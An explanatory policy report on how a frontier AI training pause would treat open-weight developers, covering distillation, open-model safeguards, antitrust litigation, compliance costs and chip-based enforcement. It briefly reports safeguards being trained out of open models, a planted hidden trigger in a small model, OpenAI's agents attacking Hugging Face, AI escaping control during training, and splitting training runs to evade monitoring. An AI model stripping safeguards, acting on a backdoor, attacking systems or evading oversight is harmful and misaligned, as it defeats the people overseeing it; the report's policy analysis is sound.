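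Open developers may keep up by copying the leading companies' methods. After OpenAI released o1, its first full reasoning model, several companies built their own within months. Epoch AI roughly estimates that training o1 took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and that training DeepSeek's R1 took about a tenth of that. Once one developer has shown that something can be done, others know it is worth trying. But the leading companies can copy open developers just as easily, and open developers still spend more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which they wouldn't need to do if copying were enough.

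Distillation helps the followers more than the leaders, and experiments show that it works. DeepSeek trained smaller Alibaba models on R1's outputs. The version with 32 billion parameters scored 62% on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, compared with 72% for R1 itself. The versions with 7 billion and 1.5 billion parameters scored 49% and 34%, so very small models acquire much less of R1's ability. Distillation reduced the pretraining compute needed by a factor of a hundred or more on some mathematics questions, but only by a factor of a few on GPQA. Epoch AI's analyst guesses, with low confidence, that the reduction is several-fold across a broad range of tasks, which would narrow a tenfold gap in compute without closing it.

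Distillation also takes little data. Distilling R1 took about 4 billion tokens, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from conversations with Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of distilling Claude.

None of this shows how far behind the Chinese companies would be without closed models. R1 is open-weight, so experiments with its outputs show that the technique works, but not that anyone depends on American companies for it. MiniMax's 100 billion tokens could improve a model's post-training, but reasoning skills usually also require large-scale reinforcement learning, which each company has to do for itself. Measuring dependence properly would require training the same model with and without the distilled data, and outsiders can't do that for Kimi K3.

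Lambert thinks distillation contributed relatively little to K3. Moonshot says K3 trains about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2 because of changes to the network's design, training and data. One of the design changes builds on academic work published in late 2024, so it did not come from a closed company's model. But Lambert is relying on what Moonshot chose to publish, and a company accused of distillation has little reason to publish evidence of it. Amodei, whose company made the accusation, claims that distillation can bring the best Chinese models to within a few months of the best American ones but cannot make them equal. A lag of several months is consistent with both views, so it doesn't show which is right.

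During a freeze, existing closed models would stay on sale, so open developers could keep distilling from them until they had caught up. They would lose only the newer, stronger models they could otherwise have learned from. Some versions of a pause might help them. Under the AI Futures Project's 100% setting, the extra supply of inference would presumably make outputs cheaper to buy in bulk. Under its milder setting, open developers could read the safety research that companies had to publish.

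For these reasons, a year is a reasonable estimate but could easily be too long. It could also be too short if governments cracked down on distillation or companies withdrew their best models from sale. Open developers' dependence on the frontier would matter more past the frozen level, because they would have nothing stronger to distil and would have to make discoveries with a fraction of the leaders' compute. Open models might pass that level slowly, but the evidence doesn't suggest that they would stop there by themselves.

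### When open models reach the limit

If the limit applies to open developers, they have to stop like everyone else, and Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek would be among the first affected. The promise of an exemption would still hold for the ten-person lab with its court records, but other open developers would be exempt only while their models were behind the frontier. Advocates could defend this if they had said only that most AI would be unaffected, but not if they had told open developers that the rule was not about them.

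If the limit doesn't apply to open developers, the best model in the world will eventually be an open-weight one that the closed companies were forbidden to train. Those companies, like anyone else, could download it, sell access to it, and use it in their own research, and they would ask why they alone could not build something similar. The original danger would also return, since publishing the weights afterwards doesn't stop an AI system from escaping control during training.

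AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as time to prepare, because defenders can use the strongest closed systems before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. Lambert, who favours open models and thinks critics have exaggerated their risks, calls the lag a natural buffer and considers it very safe for the best models to be closed for several months first. A freeze would give defenders longer to prepare for the abilities that closed models already have, perhaps a year instead of seven months. But once open models had caught up, defenders would no longer have better models than attackers. If open developers then went further, each new ability would reach everyone at once.

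A freeze that bound only closed companies would also weaken a common argument for tolerating open models. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that if the big companies learned to control their own systems, the threat of an AI takeover from open models would be limited, because the closed frontier has stayed about six months ahead for years. Such a freeze would let open models catch up, removing the lead that this argument depends on.

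### Mowshowitz's dilemma

In *AI #179 Part 2*, Zvi Mowshowitz discusses the FRONTIER Act and argues that no law can both let everyone publish any open model they like, whatever the government decides, and deal with catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks. He says legislators can "pick at most one", and only if they are very good.

The argument depends on three premises. The first is that open models will become capable enough for misuse to be catastrophic. The second is that developers cannot prevent that misuse once the weights are public. The third is that nothing else the law could do, such as strengthening defences, would prevent the catastrophe.

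Mowshowitz objects only to an exemption for open models that has no upper limit on capability. He accepts that someone who expects very powerful AI can still support open release up to some level, and he concedes that this level has turned out higher than he expected. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from the summer of 2026 by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would create such an unlimited exemption. It would require large companies to be able to shut down a model or cut off its customers in an emergency. Open-weight models cannot have such a switch, so the bill covers only models that a company hosts and leaves out the ones that would be hardest to stop.

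### How dangerous open models are now

The relevant measure is marginal risk, the extra harm people could do with a newly published model beyond what they could already do with closed models, existing open models and ordinary tools. If a criminal can get the same help from a search engine, publishing the model adds little risk. Nobody has measured marginal risk well for the most serious harms.

Evidence is growing that open models are capable of hacking. An October report listed in Epoch AI's collection found that GLM-5.3 could, at modest cost, turn published security fixes for a web browser into working attacks before users had received the update. This does not prove that GLM-5.3 has increased the number of successful attacks, since closed models may be able to do the same and browser makers can respond by shipping fixes faster. But a company with a closed model can at least watch for customers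 who try to build such attacks.

Mowshowitz expected in July that open models would match Anthropic's Mythos within a year. A lag of six or seven months would have brought them there sooner, though AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat Mythos Preview's jump. Lambert thinks an open-weight Mythos would have caused relatively minor harm in July 2026. He admits that public evidence on hacking is limited and that he holds this view despite trusting many people at Anthropic. He also expects the risk to become serious as models improve, so he and Mowshowitz disagree mainly about when that will happen.

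Estimates of the harm from weapons are guesses, but the numbers are large. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* considers models that could give amateurs significant help with weapons, and estimates that releasing them openly would cause around 100,000 expected deaths a year. The same article argues that open release could still reduce a greater danger, the loss of human control over AI, because safety researchers benefit from access to weights and the public would take AI more seriously. If it reduces that danger enough, a release that kills people could save more lives than it takes. Few governments would accept that trade, but it shows that a release isn't necessarily bad on balance just because misuse causes harm.

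People already use open models to do serious harm. Stephen Casper of MIT reports in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (2025) that people who produce images of child sexual abuse prefer open models because they can run them offline, where nobody moderates the output. A frontier pause would not address this harm because it comes from models far below any proposed limit.

### Safeguards

Mowshowitz claims that open-weight frontier models are unsafe and nothing can fix this. The evidence mostly supports him for current methods. A closed company can monitor its users, block suspicious requests and ban accounts because it controls access to its model. An open developer has to put its safeguards into the weights, and anyone with the weights can train those safeguards out. Casper counted about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that people had modified specifically to remove safeguards. AISI's testers found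 that the safeguards on both Chinese models barely hindered them.

Users can even weaken a model's safeguards by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning a model for ordinary purposes made it less safe, and standard tests often missed the change. The ten-person lab could weaken its model this way by fine-tuning it on court records, without noticing.

The most promising approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. Casper reports that this makes a model about ten times more resistant to tampering. Even so, the best techniques withstood at most a couple of hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. Amodei mentions modular training, which Anthropic and the firm AE Studio have researched, as another promising method. A fix therefore can't be ruled out, but a regulator couldn't rely on any existing method today.

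A shortage of computing power might still limit misuse. A commenter on *We have no plan for preventing loss of control in open* notes that open weights give weak actors access to a model but not to the chips to run it at scale. That could hinder someone trying to run thousands of agents, but it matters much less for someone who wants instructions and a little help with mistakes, which take very little compute. Cost would not deter a single attacker either, since each attempt at AISI's simulated network attack used 100 million tokens and cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and little more than $1 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

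### The industry letter and Amodei's reply

Open developers answer that publishing models also makes everyone else safer. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter of 24 July, makes this case. Its 25 initial signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Mistral, Hugging Face and Arcee. Google and OpenAI signed later, but Anthropic did not. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, the shock of Kimi K3 prompted the letter, and the Trump administration was considering action against open models.

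The signatories argue that open weights let start-ups, universities and public bodies use advanced models without training their own or paying frontier prices. Mozilla's technology chief told Axios that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. Open models also create competition among developers and cloud companies, and let customers keep their data and avoid depending on one supplier.

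The signatories' argument about competition also implies that open models could slow frontier development. Lambert agrees with Dean Ball of OpenAI that they do, because cheap alternatives leave the leading companies with less profit to spend on the next model and make investors more cautious. Someone who wants slower progress might therefore welcome strong open models, at least while those models remain behind the frontier.

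The signatories concede that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They still oppose a ban, arguing that attackers will use advanced AI and defenders will need models with comparable abilities. They add that closed models can be breached or fail in ways outsiders can't see, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. With open models, they argue, many researchers can look for weaknesses and develop safeguards, as they do with open-source software.

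This has some practical support. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July. The comparison with software is less convincing. Programmers can read source code, find a mistake and correct it, but weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read in the same way. Researchers can study them, but finding a weakness doesn't tell them how to repair it in copies that other people already have.

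Amodei replied on Anthropic's website on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated banning open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". He argued that forbidding American companies to use Chinese models would achieve little, because a ban on legitimate businesses would be unlikely to stop terrorists and criminals. But he rejected the assumption that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and he fears the opposite in biology. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a pandemic virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while producing and distributing a defence would take years even if everything went well.

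He proposed mandatory pre-release tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be fully exempt. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and whether the model behaves as its developer intends. Whether openness makes a particular model too risky would then be tested rather than assumed. He added that testing would have to be global to work, so China would have to take part.

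Both sides have commercial interests. Nvidia sells chips to those who run open models, while Anthropic sells access to closed ones and would gain from restrictions on its competitors. Their arguments therefore have to be judged mostly on their merits. On defence, each side is right about some threats. Hacking best supports the signatories' argument, because a security team can use an open model to find and repair a flaw within days. Even there, some defenders move slowly. Papadatos, a critic quoted in The Next Web, observes that a hospital, unlike a ransomware gang, can't change its tactics in a week. In biology, access to a model doesn't shorten the time needed to vaccinate a population.

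This leaves Mowshowitz's dilemma largely intact, but it applies more to guaranteeing safety than to reducing risk. He expects that when Mythos-level open models arrive, people will repair some vulnerabilities in time and suffer the consequences of the rest. By funding defence, a law could help people repair more of them in time without restricting any open models. But it could not guarantee that a catastrophe would be prevented if a sufficiently dangerous model were available to anyone, and the threat from biology makes it unwise to rely on defence alone.

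The dilemma is even sharper for a pause, because its advocates want to limit how capable models become. If some developers are allowed to exceed that limit, it has failed, whether or not anyone misuses the resulting models. A pause therefore has to cover open models above the limit.

### What one limit for everyone would leave open

If the same limit applied to open and closed models, open developers could keep improving their models after a pause began. They could still add about 8 points on Epoch AI's index, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Users would notice an improvement of that size.

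Open developers could also keep making models smaller and cheaper after they reached the limit. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year. If that continued, people could eventually run something like today's best closed model at home, even if no one trained a more capable one. A limit defined by capability would allow this, but a compute threshold that regulators kept lowering might not.

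Amodei's proposal would add a test at release. An open model could fail it while a closed model with the same abilities passes, because an open developer can't count on safeguards that users may remove. Developers could respond by offering restricted access to researchers, as under tiered release. Mowshowitz also supports this option, as long as developers don't simply send out download links. Meta sent out links to its first Llama model, and the weights leaked.

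The ten-person lab might therefore still get a better base model every few months for about a year, but after that new models would mostly be cheaper rather than better.

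## Whether a freeze locks smaller labs out of the market

A ten-person lab that adapts other people's models mainly needs a supply of good base models. A company that trains and sells its own models worries instead that a pause would stop it from catching up with larger competitors. Critics raised this objection repeatedly in September 2026, often using the word "freeze". The word can mean at least three rules, which affect competition in very different ways.

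### Three kinds of freeze

A standstill bars each company from training anything more capable than its own best model on the day the freeze begins. A catch-up rule lets every company train models as capable as the leader's best, but no more capable. A common ceiling bans new training beyond a level that regulators choose, which may be above or below the leader's. Companies keep the models they already have.

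Suppose a leader scores 160 on Epoch AI's capability index and a follower scores 153. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, the follower is six months behind. The next table assumes that both companies improve at that rate whenever the rule lets them.

| Rule | Leader's final score | Follower's final score | Follower stops after | Lasting gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No freeze | Keeps rising | Keeps rising | Never | 7 points |
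| Standstill | 160 | 153 | No time at all | 7 points |
| Catch-up rule | 160 | 160 | 6 months | None |
| Common ceiling at 164 | 164 | 164 | About 9 months | None |
| Common ceiling at 156 | 160, from its existing model | 156 | Under 3 months | 4 points |

A freeze that holds each company at its present level favors the leader. The gap is no wider than if both companies kept improving at the same pace, but the follower can no longer overtake, however good its ideas are. A start-up that has no model yet is even worse off, because it has no present level and so, on a literal reading, could not train anything.

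The catch-up rule helps the follower draw level with the leader. The follower would reach 160 in six months with or without a freeze, but without one the leader would be at 167 by then. The follower would need longer if its own progress slowed during the freeze.

The effect of a common ceiling depends on where it is set. If the ceiling is 164, the leader reaches it first and has the best model to itself for another six months. A ceiling of 156 would stop the follower while the leader keeps selling a model that nobody else may lawfully match. MIRI's draft treaty could have this second effect, because its limit is below the frontier and it lets people keep existing models. Followers would have to wait for training methods that could match those models within the limit.

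The 2023 open letter amounted to a catch-up rule, since it set the limit at GPT-4, the leader's own model.

### The objection from smaller companies

David Bellamy is a research scientist at the Institute of Foundation Models, which develops open-source AI with backing from the United Arab Emirates. He put his institute's model about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic, the same gap as in the example. In WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, an NPR report, he predicts that under an industry-wide freeze "whoever has the strongest model today is going to dominate the market share". That forecast would be reasonable for a standstill, but under a catch-up rule his institute could match that model within a year or so.

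Some people appear to want a standstill. Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, has called for a negotiated freeze with China on training and releasing new models. If the freeze covered every new model, it would also stop labs behind the frontier. Amodei instead wants to slow the frontier companies. If they slowed down and Bellamy's institute did not, the gap between them would shrink.

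Nick Frosst, co-founder of the Toronto start-up Cohere, told NPR that a privately arranged blanket slowdown would lock in the advantage of the few labs with the most compute, capital and distribution. His objection doesn't depend on the gap between models. Perplexity, which runs an AI search service, said people should be sceptical whenever a company asks for regulation that protects its own market position. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two US antitrust agencies, warned that rivals who are locked out can only sell to the incumbent or close.

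Bellamy, Frosst and Perplexity all speak for organisations that compete with the leading labs. They may still be right, but none of them gave NPR any data on how a freeze would affect market share. AI training has never been frozen before, so the dispute is over predictions of how this market would work.

### What the leaders would keep

An advocate of a common ceiling can answer Bellamy that trailing labs would catch up with the leaders, who could no longer pull ahead again by releasing a better model. A freeze might also make businesses more willing to choose a cheaper supplier, because they would no longer risk being left behind when the leader's next model comes out.

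Frosst's objection is harder to answer. Suppose a leader has 500,000 chips, with 200,000 serving customers and 300,000 doing research and training. If a freeze idled 200,000 of the research chips, the company could use them to double the service it sells without buying hardware. It could then cut prices until a follower couldn't earn back the cost of training its own model. The AI Futures Project's rule on inference for outside customers would push companies in this direction. Cheaper inference would help developers who build on the leaders' models but hurt those who compete with them. Smaller developers would benefit more if the leaders rented out the chips instead.

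Customers are also slow to switch suppliers because they have signed contracts, connected their software to one supplier's model and trained their staff to use it. Meanwhile, the market leader collects records of where its agents fail and which answers people correct, and can use them to make its product more reliable without crossing the freeze's ceiling, especially if regulators define that ceiling by training compute or a few benchmarks.

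Leaders might not lose their next product in a freeze if they have already trained it. Suppose the leader in the example has an internal model that scores 165 when a ban on new training above 160 begins. If the ban covers only training, the company can wait until the follower reaches 160 and then sell the better model. Regulators could also forbid its release, or they could instead set everyone's limit at 165. The higher limit would be fairer to followers, but it would let more companies build models at a level that the public had not seen and outside researchers had not examined.

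Money raised during the freeze would also matter after it ended. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI are both trying to dominate the market before share listings that could raise tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. A company that sold shares while it was ahead could buy enough chips to pull ahead again once training resumed. A trailing lab might therefore catch up during the freeze and fall behind again within months of its end.

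Revenue tests like the one in California's law would not remove these advantages. They can exempt a small company from reports and audits, but a small company exempt from the ceiling could build the new frontier models.

The argument that a freeze entrenches the leading lab is therefore strong against a standstill and against a ceiling below the leader's level. It is weaker against a catch-up rule, which lets a follower gain a comparable model, but it still applies in part because the follower gains none of the leader's other assets. Regulators could reduce the leader's remaining advantages by applying the rule to releases as well as training and by making spare chips available to rent on equal terms.

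### Why an agreement is a different matter from a law

Four consumers have taken Frosst's complaint of a "privately coordinated" slowdown to court. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, and on 18 September they sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in a federal court in California. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that they want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They argue that slower progress makes a subscription worth less.

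The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* are suing under section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. They seek an injunction and treble damages (three times the loss they can prove). *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely entirely on public statements and press reports, and do not claim that the companies' safety worries are false. They treat Amodei's essay of 12 September as the offer and his rivals' approving replies as the acceptance.

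Amodei had written that the companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations. Altman said two days later that OpenAI would not wait for one, and the next day his policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs cite this sequence as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead. It may prove less than they hope, because companies can praise the same idea in public without promising each other anything, and work on shared safety tests is not an agreement to delay releasing models.

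SpaceXAI tried to leave the joint case and take its dispute to arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed in October, as Koenig (2026) reports in *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*. By 16 November the judge had refused to separate the company from the case, according to Mathur-Ashton (2026) in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*. The ruling did not decide whether the four companies had an agreement or whether such an agreement would be illegal.

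The plaintiffs do not object to a company that slows down by itself. Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements, and a company acting alone has not made one. Companies that each obey the same statute have not made one either, because Congress made the decision for them. Congress can also permit conduct that the Act would otherwise forbid. A pause imposed by federal law would therefore avoid the main legal question in *Buist*, even if it required exactly the same restraint.

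A private agreement to limit competition is hard to defend on safety grounds. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that the National Society of Professional Engineers could not justify banning competitive bidding by its members on the ground that competition was itself dangerous. The society had argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. An unnamed expert cites this case in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, and doubts that agencies may weigh safety against a loss of competition at all. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes the plaintiffs making almost the same argument, that antitrust laws "do not permit competitors to decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous".

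Companies can still cooperate on a good deal of safety work. In 2014 the two federal antitrust agencies said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* compares this with exchanging information about model vulnerabilities, incidents and defensive techniques. Talks about release dates, training budgets or the pace of development are riskier, because companies normally compete on them.

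The companies have asked for more protection than that. They approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the law already allows legitimate safety work. Most of the experts the Chamber consulted also opposed an exemption but would welcome guidance, such as a letter in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. Guidance would not stop subscribers from suing, because it covers only how the agencies use their own discretion. One expert preferred that the government regulate frontier AI in advance.

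The lawsuit and the smaller companies' complaint are less similar than they seem. If four leaders agreed to slow only themselves, subscribers might get worse products, but Cohere and Bellamy's institute could catch up more easily. The Supreme Court reasoned in a 1986 case that a company can't recover damages when its rivals conspire to raise prices, because it stands to gain from the higher prices. A restraint that also bound smaller labs would be a greater threat to them, and a statute could legally impose one.

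### What rules cost a small developer

A rule can cost a small lab money even if it permits the lab's work. Compliance that costs $500,000 a year would take 0.1% of revenue at a company with $500 million in sales, but 10% at one with $5 million. *An open letter to Dario* (Gold, 2026) argues that this burden only grows, because every incident adds a rule and nobody removes the old ones. It also argues that regulation ends up protecting the largest companies, because they help write the rules and can afford the lawyers. Gold, who builds AI infrastructure for a living, gives no figures.

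There are few good figures on what compliance costs small model developers, and the better-known estimates are for a different kind of rule. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organisation takes money from large technology companies, estimated that the draft EU AI Act would cost a small business up to €400,000 for one high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants. Researchers at the Centre for European Policy Studies, who had worked on the European Commission's cost study, replied that most of this was for a quality management system, which many companies already had. These estimates are of little use for judging the cost of a training limit, because a lab far below the limit might have nothing to file.

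Waiting for approval could cost a smaller lab more than the paperwork. The MIRI draft requires approval for monitored runs, and a lab that had already reserved 1,000 H100s at $2 an hour each would pay $48,000 for each day it waited, or $1.44 million for a 30-day month. The lab could avoid this by booking the chips after approval, but there might be none left. A frontier company could use its idle chips for other work while it waited.

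High thresholds mostly avoid these costs. The FRONTIER Act's audit duty begins at $1 billion of AI spending, so even a $10 million audit would be only 1% of that. Gold's worry is more justified for rules with low thresholds, or with thresholds that legislators can later lower.

### Compulsory open weights

Gold wants a different law, which would require any AI model a company offers to the public to have open weights. Under that law, Anthropic would have had to publish the weights of Fable on the day it went on sale. The law would not cover models kept for internal use or research.

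He believes this would slow the frontier. He doesn't explain how, though he expects it to require a real sacrifice. The likely mechanism is lost profit. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to develop and $2 per million tokens to run. If its developer charges $10 per million, it recovers the $1 billion after selling 125 trillion tokens. Once the weights are public, any cloud company can offer the same model, and competition might push the price down to $2.50. The developer would then have to sell 2,000 trillion tokens, sixteen times as many, while sharing customers with those companies. Investors would be much less willing to pay for the next model.

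The ten-person lab would do well at first, since it could adapt the best commercial models. Smaller companies that sell their own models would not do well, because Gold's rule applies to companies of any size. Cohere, for example, would have to give away its products too. Much of the remaining profit would go to whoever could run models most cheaply, probably big cloud companies such as Google, which would lose the exclusive use of its models but keep its data centres.

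A developer could get around Gold's law by keeping its best model private and selling the software or drug designs the model produced, though Gold claims there is nothing in the law "to game or dodge". The developer could also use the model to build a successor, and the law would make this more attractive relative to selling access.

The proposal also sets no limit on capability. It might reduce the money available for frontier training, but no one could recall a frontier model once it went on sale. Gold's law would help many open developers and remove one kind of entrenchment, but it would also remove the safeguards that closed companies can apply after release. It is therefore a poor substitute for a pause if the goal is to keep dangerous capabilities out of circulation.

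### Small copies of large models

Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose a milder form of compulsory openness. A lab that released a frontier model would have one to three months to publish an "analog", a small model trained on the same data and then distilled from the large one. The analog would have 0.5% to 5% of the large model's parameters and a licence that lets almost anyone use and change it. The lab would also have to describe the training data in general terms and publish its training scripts or equivalent documentation.

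The main purpose is safety research, in which outside researchers would look for faults and remedies in the small model and the lab would apply their findings to the large one. In one experiment that Upadhyay and colleagues cite, researchers planted a hidden trigger in a model with half a billion parameters. They then stopped the trigger from working with a steering vector, a list of numbers that changes a model's behaviour when added to its internal signals. When they translated the vector for use in two larger models, the trigger's success rate fell from nearly 100% to under 5%. The larger of the two had only 3 billion parameters. A second study transferred vectors to a model with 8 billion, still far smaller than a frontier model. Upadhyay and colleagues concede that some behaviour may appear only at the largest scale.

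They put the cost of an analog with 8 billion parameters at $92,759, or about 0.1% of a frontier training budget. All four work at Martian, an AI company, and one also co-wrote the experiment with the hidden trigger, so they have an interest in showing that the policy is cheap and useful. Their figure looks too low. It covers 5,700 chip-hours of training, enough for about 200 billion tokens at half of an H100's peak speed. The proposal requires the same training data as the frontier model, and even many open models are now trained on 15 trillion tokens or more. By the usual formula, training a dense analog on 15 trillion tokens would take about 400,000 chip-hours and cost roughly $5 million at the paper's prices, which a frontier company could still easily afford.

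A regular supply of well-made small models under a permissive licence would be valuable to the ten-person lab. Some could be fairly large under the size rule. An analog of a model the size of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, could have between 14 billion and 140 billion. Cohere and Bellamy's institute would gain less, because Upadhyay and colleagues want analogs to be too weak to compete with the original products. They cite Meta's report that its open Llama models did not measurably reduce its revenue from selling access to models. That is weak evidence about what would happen to OpenAI or Anthropic, since Meta earns most of its money from advertising.

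The policy also depends on new frontier releases, so if a pause stopped them, the duty to publish analogs would soon have nothing to apply to. Legislators could address this by requiring an analog of every frontier model already on sale when the pause began. Smaller labs would then receive one good set of base models, but they would have to improve those themselves or find newer ones from developers still working below the limit.

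## How a pause would be enforced and whom enforcement reaches

A developer who intends to break a pause won't report the forbidden training run, so a government needs another way to detect it. It could track AI chips wherever they are, or place auditors inside the few companies most likely to build dangerous models. Chip tracking can reach universities, start-ups and cloud customers whose work has never been close to the frontier. Auditing doesn't affect them, but it also can't restrain anyone outside the audited companies.

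### What each line means in chips

Suppose an H100-class chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of its peak speed and slightly less than earlier sections assumed. In a day it performs about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations, so a run of F FLOP takes

F / (3.5 × 10¹⁹) chip-days.

The next table applies this to the main lines.

| Line, in FLOP | Chip-days | Chips to finish in a month | Chips to finish in a year | Who trains at this scale |
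|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 290 | 10 | 1 | University groups and start-ups with a server or two |
| 10²³ | 2,900 | 100 | 8 | Small labs making models that run on a phone |
| 10²⁴ | 29,000 | 1,000 | 80 | The Allen Institute, Arcee, the Swiss universities |
| 10²⁵ | 290,000 | 10,000 | 800 | Meta and other large open developers |
| 10²⁶ | 2.9 million | 100,000 | 8,000 | The leading companies |

The one-year column matters most to inspectors, because a violator willing to train for longer needs fewer chips. To prevent year-long runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, inspectors would have to track clusters of about 8,000 chips or more, which very few universities or start-ups own. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would lower that threshold to about 80 chips, and many universities and start-ups own clusters of that size.

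Small clusters are also harder to find. Scher and colleagues think governments could easily locate data centres with 100,000 chips and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Governments could therefore probably find the relevant clusters at the start of a pause at 10²⁶. But if training methods became three times as efficient each year, the number of chips needed would fall from 8,000 to about 100 in four years.

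### Registering the chips

The MIRI draft requires governments to monitor every cluster with more computing speed or more memory than sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, are connected by fast links, or work together on the same job. Governments would therefore have to monitor three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building.

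Each government has 120 days to find all such clusters on its territory and bring them into declared facilities. It can use sales records, interview data-centre technicians and send the police to search for hidden chips. It then gives the treaty's technical body a register of the chips' locations, types, serial numbers and network connections, and updates it every 90 days. Moving chips requires 14 days' notice and approval. A broken chip counts as working until inspectors certify its destruction. Inspectors follow new chips from the factory to a declared facility.

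Owners would keep their chips under these rules, though some would have to move them. Large data centres could stay where they are, but a university might have to move a small cluster into a bigger facility and use it remotely. Scher and colleagues don't consider this very onerous, because cloud customers already use chips remotely.

Inspectors then have to check what the registered chips are doing. They can watch the site in person or with tamper-proof cameras, and measure its power use, heat and network traffic. The operator may have to declare each job, and inspectors can rerun some to see whether the results match. Inspectors can also require slower cables between chips, since training needs far more communication between them than inference. If no method gives enough assurance, the operator must switch the chips off.

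Remote checks built into the chips might eventually replace some inspectors. Scher and colleagues expect secure versions to take two to five years to develop, and technicians would then need perhaps another year or two to add them to existing chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues also favour hardware controls, including chips that enforce a cap on FLOP or need a licence to keep running. A hardware cap could spare small users an inspection, but they would have to buy chips that someone else could restrict.

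### Who comes into view

Under the MIRI draft, even some people who only run models would need registered hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1,400 gigabytes when compressed to four bits each. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory. A hospital that wanted to keep all of K3 on its own AI chips would therefore need a monitored cluster, even if it never trained a model. It could avoid this by keeping part of the model in ordinary memory, but the model would run more slowly.

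The ten-person lab with its court records has a similar problem. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B on 2 billion tokens takes about 145 chip-days, which is below the draft's threshold for approval. But standard training methods need about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 6,500 gigabytes for this model, which is the memory of about eighty H100s. So the lab would have to rent a registered cluster, and inspectors might ask to rerun its job on the court records. The lab could stay on sixteen chips by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged, as many small labs already do.

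Most small developers would deal with the cloud company rather than an inspector. Al Ramiah and colleagues want sellers of compute to verify their customers' identities, much as banks do. If the threshold were 10²⁶ FLOP, a cloud company would need to look closely only at customers renting about 100,000 chips for a month. If it were 10²², the company would have to look at anyone renting ten chips for that long.

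A customer could try to avoid notice by dividing a training run among several cloud companies. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls this "compute structuring", after the practice of splitting bank deposits to keep each below the amount a bank must report. If a violator split a run of 10²⁶ FLOP evenly among ten providers, each would see only 10²⁵. Regulators could lower the reporting threshold tenfold or make the providers compare their records, but either change would affect more customers who had done nothing wrong.

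A less strict system could spare nearly all of them. According to Al Ramiah and colleagues, regulatory proposals often use a capacity of 10²⁰ operations a second as the threshold for scrutinizing a cluster. That is the peak speed of about 100,000 H100s, over 6,000 times the size of the smallest cluster the MIRI draft would monitor. But a developer with a cluster just under that threshold could perform 10²⁶ operations in about a month.

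### Forbidden research

Counting chips doesn't stop anyone from making better use of them, so the MIRI draft also restricts research. The restrictions cover better AI chips, ways of training outside monitored facilities, and training methods that would greatly increase the capability of general-purpose models or sharply reduce the compute they need. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain legal if it doesn't advance general abilities.

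An international office would sort restricted research into two classes, controlled and prohibited. Researchers could continue controlled work under monitoring, but no one could do, fund, host, teach or publish prohibited work.

These limits on research could affect open developers more than the training cap. Anyone may train with less than 10²² FLOP without permission, but the research limits have no minimum threshold, so a student who tested a much more efficient training method on one graphics card could break them. Their scope is also unclear. The article covers methods that "dramatically reduce" the compute a developer needs, while the commentary on it says the ban must cover all research that might make training more efficient.

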